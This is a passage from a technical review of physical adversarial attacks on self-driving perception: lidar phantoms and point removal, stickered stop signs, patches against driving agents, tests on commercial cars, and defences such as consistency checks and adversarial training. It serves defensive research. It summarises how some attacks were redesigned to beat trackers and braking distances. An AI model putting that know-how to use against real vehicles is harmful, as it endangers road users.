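and the software accepts the match if τ is 0.5. At 20 metres the IoU would be 0.25 and the match would fail. Raising τ to 0.7 would also expose the phantom at 30 metres, but the software would then reject more real cars whose boxes are slightly inaccurate. It would also have to treat the rejected lidar object as doubtful instead of simply passing it on to the planner.

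In an April 2026 review, Khan and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit the redundancy that should make a car safe. They began with 124 papers and kept 48 published between 2019 and 2025, which they sorted into 20 methods of attack. Most attack a single sensor, and only a few examine fusion. They also ran a simulation in which coordinated infrared and lidar signals create a phantom. This supports the claim that attacks on fusion are possible, but too little work has been published to show how often they would succeed on the road. A review of published attacks also can't measure how many attacks fusion prevents, since researchers are more likely to publish the ones that work.

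A second sensor therefore protects best when an attack affects only one sensor and the software checks whether the sensors contradict each other. Much of the research on single sensors omits this protection, so the attack success rates it reports can overstate the risk to a car with several sensors. LoGoNet's results are evidence that adding a camera is not enough.

### Checks and sensor design

A lidar detector's output can be checked without a second sensor. A solid car stops laser beams, so a detected box is suspicious if it contains a lot of free space or if beams seem to pass through it. Sun and colleagues wrote a program, CARLO, that applies this check to a detector's boxes without changing the detector. It reduced the average success rate of their attacks from about 80 to 5.5 per cent. They also designed a detector that first processes the scan from the sensor's viewpoint, which makes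 it easier to tell which objects block others. This reduced the rate to 2.3 per cent.

Those results are for phantoms made from at most 200 points. The phantoms in ATLAS contain up to 1,000 points copied from real vehicles, and the simulation deletes the points behind them that a solid car would block. These phantoms leave much less for such a check to detect. ATLAS did not test CARLO, so CARLO's effect on them is unknown.

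Removal attacks leave a different trace. An empty road returns points from its surface, but a sector in which an attacker has suppressed the returns may contain no points from either the hidden car or the road. If the software marks such a sector as unknown instead of free, it can slow the vehicle in response. Wet asphalt also returns few points, so this approach would slow the vehicle in some harmless situations too.

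Other checks, such as ADoPT and TC2, which Nagata and colleagues name, compare successive scans. A simple version tests whether a vehicle could have driven to where it appears. At 30 metres per second, a car moves 3 metres between scans a tenth of a second apart, so it can't have reached the middle of a space that was empty for 10 metres around in the previous scan. But a child who steps out from behind a van also appears suddenly, so before it rejects an object, the software has to check whether the object could have come from an area that was hidden in earlier scans. Waiting for several detections before accepting an object is a weaker defence, because a phantom that lasts 3.2 seconds, as in ATLAS, can outlast the wait.

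A car can check its lidar-based position against motion sensors, which false laser light doesn't affect. Nagata and colleagues compare the direction and speed calculated from lidar with those from motion sensors, and switch to the motion sensors when the two disagree. They report more than 90 per cent accuracy in detecting the position errors caused by an attack. Position estimates from motion sensors alone drift over time, so the switch can only be temporary.

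Manufacturers can also change the lidar itself. Cao and colleagues suggested accepting light from a narrower angle, filtering out other wavelengths, varying the pulses and occasionally switching off the laser to check for light that should not be there. Narrower angles and filters also weaken the real signal and shorten the sensor's range. Software could examine the shape of each returning pulse, but Nagata and colleagues point out that most commercial lidars don't make this raw data available.

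Varied pulse timing and fingerprints have proved useful against chosen patterns of false points, but not against the removal of real ones. They also can't expose a mirror or a shaped object on a car's roof, because the light that returns from either is the sensor's own and carries the correct fingerprint. A camera may still reveal the hidden cone or car if the fusion software lets the image overrule an apparently empty point cloud.

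## When a perception error changes what the vehicle does

If the detector misses a stop sign in one camera frame out of twenty, the car will almost certainly still stop. Tracking, prediction, planning and control come between the detector and the brakes, often with a map and other sensors, and each of these can correct an error, pass it on or make it worse. An attack succeeds at the component level if a single model, such as the detector, gives a wrong output, and at the vehicle level if the car then does something wrong, such as driving across the stop line. Most published success rates for attacks on cameras and lidar are component-level, so assessing the danger on the road also requires knowing how often a wrong output leads to wrong driving.

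### Ten misses in a row

A tracker predicts where each known object should appear in the next frame and looks for a detection near that position. When it finds none, it usually keeps the object for a while, because detectors often miss real objects for a frame or two. Suppose it drops an object only after ten successive misses. If the detector misses each frame with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the chance that it misses every frame in a given ten-frame window is

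0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. With a miss probability of 0.9, the chance is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35 per cent.

A three-second approach at 20 frames a second gives 60 frames, which contain many overlapping ten-frame windows. An attack that causes a miss in half of all frames therefore has about a 2.5 per cent chance of producing the ten misses in a row needed to defeat this tracker, compared with about 99 per cent for an attack that works in nine frames out of ten.

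Real misses are correlated, however. Suppose the detector still misses half of all frames, but a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next 95 per cent likely. The chance of missing a whole ten-frame window is now

0.5 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.32,

more than 300 times the figure for independent misses. A detector that misses exactly every other frame also has a miss rate of 50 per cent, but this tracker would never lose the object. An average miss rate therefore cannot predict whether the car keeps track of a sign.

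The distance at which the tracker loses the sign matters too. If a car needs 15 metres to stop, it can lose a sign at 40 metres and find it again at 25 with no effect on its driving. Losing the sign at 5 metres may not matter either, if the car is already braking.

### Where errors stop and where they grow

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones and graphed how each attack could lead through software errors to a physical consequence such as a collision. Each link in the graph has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. For a misread traffic sign, one condition is that the car has no map data. A car with a map of stop signs can stop for one that its camera misses, but the map won't help with a temporary sign at roadworks.

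Tracking helps with missed objects but can make false ones worse. The tracker keeps following an object through gaps in detection, so an attack must work in nearly every frame to hide a real object but can fail in some frames and still keep a phantom in place.

Prediction can enlarge a small error. Suppose false detections make a car in the neighbouring lane appear to move 0.3 metres towards the self-driving vehicle's lane in half a second. The tracker calculates a sideways speed of 0.6 metres per second, which would carry the car another 1.8 metres over the next three seconds. If the car started 0.9 metres from the lane marking, its predicted path crosses into the vehicle's lane, and the planner may brake hard. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a similar outcome in a real experiment by Lou and colleagues, who placed objects around a parked car. The objects caused errors in the lidar detections,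 the software predicted that the parked car would move, and the self-driving system braked hard to give way to it.

Motion prediction could also make lidar phantoms more practical. A phantom directly in front of the car would trigger the brakes at once, but creating one within 5 metres of a modern sensor is difficult. A moving phantom at medium range is easier to create, and the planner may brake for it because prediction places it in the car's path a few seconds later.

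The control system can correct brief errors before they move the car far. In the road-patch example, the car left its lane in 1.3 seconds. At the same sideways acceleration, a wrong steering command lasting one 0.05-second frame moves the car little more than a millimetre, and the next frame can correct the command.

Two experts drew each of these graphs separately and then settled their differences. The graphs are qualitative, so they show where an error could stop but not how often it does. Sensor fusion is the least tested link. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only four on a system that combines sensors.

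### Altered stop signs in a full driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied how errors in detecting a stop sign affect whether a vehicle stops at the line. They tested three published attacks and four detectors (YOLO v2, v3 and v5 and Faster R-CNN) by printing full-size altered stop signs and filming them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres. For each of nine distance ranges, they calculated how often the detector found the sign.

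They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign and randomly deleted correct detections at the measured rates. The rest of the system was a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and conventional steering and speed controllers. They made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks had average component-level success rates of up to 71 per cent, but the car never crossed the stop line.

The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which was about 15 metres at 30 mph. One of the attacks on YOLO v3 worked well at long range, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90 per cent of frames.

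The highest component-level figure is also a poor measure of the attack's effect. It is YOLO v2's average miss rate, over all nine distance ranges, for a sign bearing the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 didn't detect the unaltered sign either. Its average miss rate for the unaltered sign over all nine ranges is 66 per cent, so the stickers added only 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

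Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns for the whole driving system. They concentrated on the critical range, which runs from the distance where the detector can first find an ordinary sign down to the minimum braking distance. They also accounted for how long the sign appears at each size as the vehicle approaches. The table compares the original and redesigned patterns. FTE is an attack published in 2022.

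| Attack and detector | Frames missed, all distances: original → redesigned (%) | Frames missed, critical range: original → redesigned (%) | Stop-line violations with redesigned pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 71 → 88 | 33 → 85 | 100 at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53 → 70 | 34 → 66 | 40 at 25 mph, 100 at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41 → 62 | 27 → 57 | 10 at 25 mph, 80 at 30 mph, 100 at 35 mph |

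The original patterns caused no violations in any of these settings. The redesign raised the overall miss rate by about a third and the average violation rate to about 70 per cent. The 10 per cent violation rate at 25 mph required a further change to the pattern, because a slower car needs less distance to stop and the detector easily finds the sign at close range.

The comparison includes only settings where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. It omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, which suggests the car ran some unaltered signs in those settings. However, an earlier table in the same paper reports no violations for them.

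The finding that the original attacks were harmless also depends on hard braking. The braking distances in the main test correspond to a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared. In a further test with YOLO v5 at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues also tried a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, which lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres. The original FTE pattern caused no violations with hard braking. With gentler braking, it caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracking settings, which drop an object after six misses, and in 50 per cent with Autoware.AI's, which drop it after five. The researchers report no result for an ordinary sign with gentle braking, so some of these violations may result from the detector's normal failures at long range.

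An older attack on pedestrian detection, a printed T-shirt designed to fool only the detector, did affect the whole system. In the simulator, the car hit the pedestrian wearing the shirt in 47 per cent of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. A redesigned shirt raised this to 82 per cent.

Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence of safety. A car that failed to stop at the sign in 26 per cent of approaches would have about a 5 per cent chance of stopping all ten times. The simulation also deleted each detection independently. If the real misses came in long streaks, the tracker would lose the sign more often than the simulation suggests.

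### Three driving agents in CARLA

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) placed patches in the CARLA simulator and let complete driving agents respond. This captures how the camera's view changes when the car reacts to a patch, which random deletion can't reproduce. They tested TCP, NEAT and Rails, agents that other researchers had entered in a public CARLA competition.

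The group designed some patches to stop the car and others to steer it out of its lane. The stopping patches worked on all three agents, none of which completed its route. In the test on TCP, a patch of random noise had no effect, and neither did one that the group had optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting. Three repetitions gave the same result, so the design of the patch mattered, not merely the presence of an unfamiliar object on the road.

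At first, the steering patches failed on every agent. TCP and NEAT use a model that predicts a series of points for the car to follow. The patches changed these points but hardly changed the car's steering. If the predicted points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, both agents steer towards the target instead. The points also pass through a PID controller, which calculates a command from the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

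Wong and colleagues then switched off TCP's rules, and the patches made the car leave its lane. The patches still failed on NEAT without its rules, and the group thinks the PID controller is the likely reason. But the controller doesn't stop every error. When they replaced the model's output with a constant wrong steering angle and switched off NEAT's rules, the controller passed the command on and the car left its lane. The patches may have changed the model's output too weakly or too unsteadily.

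The rules had no such effect on the stopping patches, probably because the rules check the car's direction and not whether it has a reason to stop. A car that stops without reason can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance.

The experiments cover one straight section of road and one bend, both in the same simulated town. The agents date from 2021 and 2022 and use cameras but not lidar. The group had full access to each agent's model and switched off lighting effects on the patches, which made their appearance more predictable than it would be on a real road. Protection against steering attacks is also incomplete. The group calculated that GPS rules alone make such attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the town, but this does not establish what would happen in the others.

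### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes a test on a production car in 2019. Morgulis and colleagues, from the car electronics company Harman, placed printed speed limit signs around a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h. They had no access to the car's software and had computed the alterations to the signs using their own classifiers. About 40 per cent of the altered signs misled the car's sign recognition, and those signs misled it on almost every lap.

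The 40 per cent figure applies only to the most promising signs. Morgulis and colleagues began with about 1,500 designs, displayed them on a television screen, photographed them from several angles and kept about 100 that usually misled a separate classifier. They then chose by hand which signs to print.

When shown the altered signs, the car either recognised the true speed limit, reported the false one, reported nothing, or stopped recognising signs for about a minute. The researchers counted the second and fourth outcomes as successful attacks. They counted reporting nothing as a failed attack, although a driver who relies on the system would miss the speed limit in that case too.

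Wang also led the larger study of commercial sign recognition in which 28 of 30 tests showed no effect. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, so there were five functions to test. They tested each function with three published methods of hiding a sign and computed each method's patterns on two detectors, which made 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times.

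In two combinations, the altered sign stayed hidden in all three runs. Both were tests of stop signs with the same car, and the same methods failed against that car's speed limit recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against models that the attackers had not used to design the patterns. FTE, whose creators had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, failed in every test.

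Each combination was run only three times, and an attack that works 63 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of failing all three. Many such attacks are much less likely to all fail, so the low overall rate is more reliable than the result for any one combination. The tests took place on the roof of a car park in bright sun at 5 mph, and a slow approach gives the camera many more frames in which to find the sign.

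Morgulis and colleagues read the sign-recognition output from the car's internal data network, and Wang and colleagues read it from the display. That output includes the effects of any filtering and memory the manufacturer has built in, so it is closer to vehicle-level success than a detector's bounding boxes are. Neither study shows a car speeding or running a stop sign because of the recognition error.

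### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded to the hidden sign in every trial. An ordinary tracker typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

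If the system remembers each sign it detects, an attack meant to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the system could register it, while an attack meant to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack fails in every frame during the first half of an approach and works in every frame during the second, so that its average success rate is 50 per cent. If it is meant to hide a real sign, it always fails, because the car has already stored the sign in the first half. If it is meant to create a false sign, it always succeeds.

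The researchers therefore proposed two new measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = ∏ f_i^(d / (n·v·t)),

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_i)^(d / (n·v·t)).

Here d is the distance over which the detector can normally find the sign. It is divided into n equal segments, and f_i is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack works. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time the system needs to store a sign. The car therefore has d / (v·t) opportunities to store it.

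For example, a car that travels 30 metres at 12 metres per second and needs half a second to store a sign has five opportunities. If the attack works in half the frames of every segment, the measures give

SysHA = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent and SysAA = 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent.

On the detectors for which the researchers had computed the patterns, SysHA reduced the success rate of the stickers from 57 to 7 per cent and of FTE from 48 to 5 per cent. The rate for SIB fell only from 87 to 45 per cent because it worked fairly well at all distances. On six other detectors, SIB's success rate was 12 per cent for hiding a stop sign and 64 per cent for making one appear. The commercial tests covered only hiding attacks, not attacks that make a sign appear, which memory makes easier.

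Both measures are approximations because they multiply the results for different parts of the approach as if these were independent, and they use the share of successful frames as the probability of success for a whole storage interval. If a single detection is enough to store a sign, an attack that hides the sign in only half of the frames will succeed even less often than its SysHA value indicates.

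Memory can't fully explain the low success rate, because every attack on the one car without it failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The attacks may also have failed because the commercial models differ too much from the detectors the researchers used to compute the patterns.

### Systems with fewer hand-written rules

Most of these protections depend on separate stages. A tracker needs detections, and a rule about stop signs needs a list of signs. An end-to-end model may produce neither. Zhang, Luo and colleagues excluded such systems from their review.

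*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA. Both agents combine cameras with lidar, but the researchers disturbed only the camera images, using simulated blur, electromagnetic interference or false objects. They had no access to the agents' models. The agents drove a 1.13-kilometre route with dense traffic.

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. The table shows the effect of blur at 20 frames a second.

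| Blurred frames | Transfuser: driving score (route completed, %) | Interfuser: driving score (route completed, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (100) | 74 (74) |
| Every 11th | 36 (100) | 70 (100) |
| Every 4th | 18 (100) | 26 (75) |
| All | 0.1 (65) | 1.5 (9) |

Blurring every eleventh frame, or about twice a second, reduced Transfuser's score to 36, which corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles. A tracker that tolerates several misses in a row would keep tracking through single lost frames, so this result suggests that the agent lacks an equivalent protection. The failures occurred even though the lidar was undisturbed.

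Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts the commands its model can give. Interfuser's score averaged 57 over all 18 disturbances, against 35 for Transfuser, and Sahu and colleagues credit the controller for the difference. But the controller also made Interfuser stop so often without any attack that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route.

The experiment is too small to establish this explanation. The agents differ in more than the controller, and nobody tested them with it switched off. The results are also irregular. Under attack, Interfuser completed the route in 16 of 18 settings, although it had failed to do so with clear images. Strong electromagnetic interference in every fourth frame left Transfuser with a perfect score, but the same interference in every eleventh frame reduced its score to 22. Repeated runs on several routes would show how much of this irregularity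 is due to chance.

The Carnegie Mellon study provides better evidence on rules, because it compares the same agent with and without them. TCP's rules clearly prevented the steering attack. But an agent designed without such rules might have learned to drive more robustly than TCP does with its rules switched off. Rails, which uses no GPS targets and outputs driving commands directly, would have been a useful comparison, but the steering results cover only TCP and NEAT.

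Developers can still add independent checks to an end-to-end system, such as comparing the planned path with a map, limiting sudden steering, or stopping the car when a separate monitor flags suspicious images. Sahu and colleagues built such a monitor, which compares the views of three cameras in two successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but training and testing used the same three kinds of disturbance, and the researchers left the car's response to an alarm for future work. Using fewer hand-written rules does remove some known protections, but the evidence doesn't show that developers can't replace them.

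### Overstated and understated danger

Component-level results tend to overstate the danger. They can include misses at distances where the detector would also have missed an ordinary sign, and they leave out the tracker, the map and the sign memory. A high average success rate over all frames is, on its own, weak evidence that an attack would make a car run a stop sign.

Vehicle-level results have the opposite weakness. Testing a complete system is expensive, so researchers usually try only a few scenarios. The original stop-sign attacks looked harmless until the same researchers adapted them to the braking distance. Later tests on commercial cars did not include the redesigned patterns, because the patterns had not yet worked on models other than the ones used to design them. The failure of existing attacks on a car therefore does not show that the car would resist attacks designed for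 it.

A change elsewhere in the system can also remove protection at the vehicle level. If a manufacturer makes the braking gentler for passenger comfort, the car has to recognise a stop sign from further away, where the detector is weaker. A software update that shortens the tracker's memory to remove phantom objects sooner also makes the tracker more likely to lose a real pedestrian. Component-level results by distance remain useful because a developer can use them to rerun the simulation with the new braking or tracking settings without filming the signs again.

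## Whether rare cases and attacks reveal the same weaknesses

A detector may miss both pedestrians in fog and stop signs with stickers designed to fool it. If both errors have the same cause, training on either kind of input should reduce both. Otherwise, each error needs its own tests and fix.

### Expected harm and worst case

Testers look for corner cases mainly to reduce the harm a vehicle causes on average. Let H(x) be the average harm when the vehicle meets condition x, and P(x) the number of times it meets that condition per mile. The expected harm per mile is

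R = Σ P(x) · H(x), over all conditions x.

An adversarial test looks for the most harmful input among the altered versions N(x) that its rules allow:

W = max H(x′), over all x′ in N(x).

Unlike W, R depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a stop sign can have any of 10,000 equally likely patterns of dirt, and H is 1 if the detector misses the sign and 0 if it doesn't. Detector A misses the sign with one pattern, and detector B with 2,000. W is 1 for both, although A misses the sign in 0.01 per cent of approaches and B in 20 per cent. Detector C recognises the sign under every pattern, so its W is 0, but it misses every sign in fog, which is not among the allowed changes. If 1 per cent of approaches are foggy and fog doesn't affect A, C misses a hundred times as many signs as A.

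A low W limits the average harm from changes in the set but not from anything outside it, because W is a maximum over the set and an average cannot exceed a maximum.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that recent lidar detectors, though more accurate on benchmark data, are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as their predecessors. Among the more powerful designs, those that divide space into small cubes were more sensitive to shifted points than those that divide it into vertical columns.

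### How often an attack would have to occur

Suppose a car meets a certain kind of roadworks once per 100,000 miles and mishandles it 1 per cent of the time. The failure rate per mile is

1/100,000 × 0.01 = 1/10,000,000,

or one failure per 10 million miles. An attack that succeeds half the time causes just as many failures if cars meet it once per 5 million miles:

1/5,000,000 × 0.5 = 1/10,000,000.

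Detectors do fail at such rates. The printed camouflage of Lyu and colleagues hid a real car from black-box models in 51 per cent of samples. But those were detector errors, and if only one in ten led to wrong driving, cars would have to meet the attack once per 500,000 miles for it to cause as many failures as the roadworks. The comparison also assumes equal harm per failure, but an attacker who picks a fast, busy junction could do more damage with fewer attempts.

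A developer can calculate this break-even frequency but can't estimate the real frequency of attacks from past records, as meteorologists do with fog. Attackers choose the place, time and vehicle, so they can target the junction where a detector is weakest. Attacks can also become more common after a conference paper describes one that works, because others can copy it. Even 300 million miles without an attack are therefore little evidence about the month after someone publishes a working pattern. Because all cars in a fleet usually run the same software, one pattern may also work on thousands of them.

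Insurers can estimate burglary rates, even though burglars choose their targets, because they have records of many past burglaries. Attacks on self-driving perception have no comparable record yet. Until they do, any estimate of how often they happen has to be a range of assumed frequencies, given with the break-even frequency to show which of them would matter.

### Are adversarial examples corner cases?

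The argument that rare cases and attacks reveal the same weaknesses starts from the training data. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input that has almost no probability under that data. Adversarial examples also seem to lie where the data is thin, since cameras practically never record pixel changes that all push a model's score the same way. If models err on both because they were trained on too few such inputs, the two are the same problem, and broader training data is the remedy.

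Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested part of this question on an artificial image classification task, for which they could generate practically unlimited training data. They compared ordinary adversarial examples with ones that had to stay on the manifold, the set of images the task can produce. This restriction removed 90 per cent of the adversarial errors. The remaining errors lay mostly near the true boundary between the classes, like the model's ordinary errors on difficult images.

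Most of these adversarial examples therefore lay outside the data. But the proposed remedy of more data works poorly, because adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere even when training approximated infinite data. Adding images of the same kind never fills the space between them. Training with random noise, which spreads the data into that space, had an effect similar to the restriction. This suggests that another million miles of recordings would help a carmaker much more with rare cases such as overturned lorries than with computed adversarial patterns.

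Some attacks use familiar inputs. The phantoms in ATLAS consist of lidar points that Zhang and colleagues copied from real vehicles, with brightness values adjusted for distance. Detectors are trained on thousands of such cars, so a novelty score would be unlikely to flag a phantom. The phantom still satisfies Schmidt and colleagues' general definition, because the combination of a car's points and the label "empty road" has almost no probability. But it fits neither of their two types, because the input and the label are individually familiar.

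A different argument links the two through geometry. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a linear classifier and an image to which someone adds random noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel value and causes an error with probability μ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, d is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. In a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy version lies √3,072 × 0.1 ≈ 5.5 from the original, about 24 times as far. A classifier that rarely errs in heavy noise therefore still has an error very close to the original image, and a search can find it.

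Several neural networks came close to this prediction for linear models. On this view, nearby adversarial errors are to be expected, and a model that still errs in random noise cannot be secure. But the formula also shows that reducing errors in noise does little to move adversarial errors further away. If a developer cuts the error rate in noise from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.31.

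### The case for keeping them apart

The conditions that cause accidental failures don't adapt to a developer's fixes. If a new version handles 99 per cent of foggy test scenes that resemble the fog on its routes, it should handle about 99 per cent of next winter's foggy scenes. An attacker can adapt to the new version, so last year's success rate may not help predict next year's.

The remedies also differ. Authorities can prosecute attackers, lidar manufacturers can make attacks harder by varying their pulses, and road authorities can replace defaced signs, but these measures don't prevent natural hazards such as fog. These differences are good reasons to separate accidents from attacks in risk estimates, as law and standards largely do.

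Rare cases and attacks can produce the same input, which weakens the argument for separate test teams. For example, a reflective surface can hide a traffic cone from lidar, and the point cloud is the same whether the surface is a mirror someone placed there or a large shop window. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same fix works for both.

### Adversarial training on small images

Adversarial training uses altered images whose changes a search has chosen to be as harmful as possible. For a model f with parameters θ and loss L, it looks for the parameters that achieve

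min over θ of E [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δ| ≤ ε.

In each round, the search finds a change δ that raises the loss as much as it can within the limit ε, and training then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image. The method requires a lot of computation because both steps repeat many thousands of times.

Ford and colleagues compared three classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a set of tiny, corrupted photographs in ten classes. One was trained normally, one on adversarial examples, and one with random noise. The table gives the percentage of images each classified correctly, averaged over five levels of corruption.

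| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Average of all corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training helped greatly against noise and some kinds of blur, and raised average accuracy by 4.6 points. But it lowered accuracy in fog by almost 18 points, and in the densest fog from 77 to 44 per cent. A plausible reason is that both special kinds of training make a model less sensitive to faint differences between pixels, and fog makes all such differences faint.

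Training with noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, though less than adversarial training did. But a classifier can resist attacks and still do badly on noisy images. An adversarially trained classifier correctly identified only 27.5 per cent of handwritten digits with scattered black or white pixels, against 81.4 per cent for an ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute the adversarially trained classifier's resistance to small attacks to a trick that works only for nearly black-and-white images.

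### From classifiers to driving detectors

Results for detectors are mixed. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) used a method called Det-AdvProp to train detectors on everyday photographs and adversarial versions of them. The detectors did better under all 15 corruptions in the standard benchmark. One model gained 2.7 points of mAP on corrupted images and a little on clean ones. The gain on corrupted images is modest, given that corruption lowers a common detector's mAP from 36.3 to 18.2.

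*COCO-O* (2023) then compared methods on photographs that differ naturally from the training set. Det-AdvProp improved performance on these too. RobustDet, which is designed to resist attacks, lost more accuracy on clean images and did poorly on the unfamiliar photographs. Both methods train on adversarial images, so their results probably differ because of how they use those images. Det-AdvProp keeps separate normalisation settings for clean and adversarial images, which lets a detector learn from the altered images without treating them as typical.

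Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how random noise and adversarial attacks affect the model that OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, random noise on its image changed the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, and the strongest attack changed it by 34.45 metres. Retraining on random noise alone reduced the attack's effect to 7.43 metres. This suggests that training on corruptions can also give strong protection against attacks, but part of the improvement may come from the extra training itself, because the comparison includes no model that received the same extra training on unaltered frames.

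The other task was detecting stop signs with YOLOv8. Chen and colleagues retrained the model on one kind of altered image at a time and tested it on the others. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5, in per cent. "One step" and "many steps" are attacks that use the model's gradient, and "stickers" is a digital version of Eykholt and colleagues' method.

| Images for retraining | Tested on noise | One step | Many steps | Stickers |
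|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Random noise | – | 89.3 | 95.6 | 84.0 |
| One step | 94.5 | – | 95.1 | 87.8 |
| Many steps | 98.9 | 85.6 | – | 85.6 |
| Stickers | 55.1 | 40.8 | 88.1 | – |
| Mixture of all four | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |

Noise and the gradient attacks seem to expose related weaknesses, since training on one helped against the others wherever there was much to gain. The stickers don't fit this pattern. Every form of retraining lowered the detector's score on them, and retraining on stickers made it much worse in noise. Many-step attacks are usually stronger, but this one barely harmed the original detector, so the scores in its column are weak evidence of robustness.

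*AdROD* (2026) also found that adversarial training of driving detectors worked when the test attack resembled the training attack, and became less effective as the attack changed. Detectors did noticeably worse when the training patches differed from the test patches in both type and object class than when they differed only in type.

None of these experiments shows an improvement for objects from classes absent from the training data. Adversarial training has no obvious way to produce one, because it alters images of known objects and keeps their labels. For example, training a detector to recognise stop signs under stickers does not teach it to recognise an overturned lorry.

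Theoretical work has not established a general rule either. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examined models that learn a misleading shortcut, such as a background that accompanies a class in 95 per cent of training images. There is usually a trade-off between resisting attacks and handling a changed mix of images, but adversarial changes improved both under specific conditions. An attacker could wait for rain, so testers can also combine the two difficulties, as *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) did by attacking images that were already corrupted.

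### Training on fog and its price

Training directly on the expected condition works more reliably than relying on transfer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, cites a lidar-camera detector for cars that was trained on a mixture of clear and artificially foggy KITTI data. This training recovered 63 per cent of the performance lost to fog but reduced clear-weather performance by 8.23 per cent. The drone detector's clear-weather performance fell by about 9 per cent. It improved at every fog level, but in heavy fog its mAP rose only from 0.022 to 0.093, which left it nearly useless.

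The expected-harm formula shows when such a trade is worthwhile. If retraining raises a detector's recall by 27 points in fog and lowers it by 8 points in clear weather, and a miss is equally harmful in both, retraining reduces expected harm only if fog makes up more than 8 / (27 + 8), or 23 per cent, of the driving, and few places are that foggy. A car could switch between two models according to the weather, but it would then have to recognise thin fog, and the detectors tested by Schmidt and colleagues were bad at that.

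Making a classifier more resistant to attacks can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. A classifier in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) correctly labels 94.2 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 69.4 per cent when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 4 of 255 steps, and 48.3 per cent at 8 steps. Training it on more unaltered images raised accuracy on ordinary images to 94.6 per cent but lowered accuracy at 8 steps to 46.6 per cent. In a smaller network the same change raised both, so the trade-off varies between networks.

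According to *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025), adversarial training often widens the differences in error between classes as well as lowering accuracy on clean images. Average scores can hide these differences. A self-driving car could become better at detecting lorries and worse at detecting children with no change in mAP.

### Retraining on a discovered failure

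Suppose a test car misses a cyclist in light fog beside a white lorry. The developer first tries to reproduce the failure by running the same software version on the same recording. If the result changes from run to run, the cause may be timing or a sensor fault, and new training images won't help.

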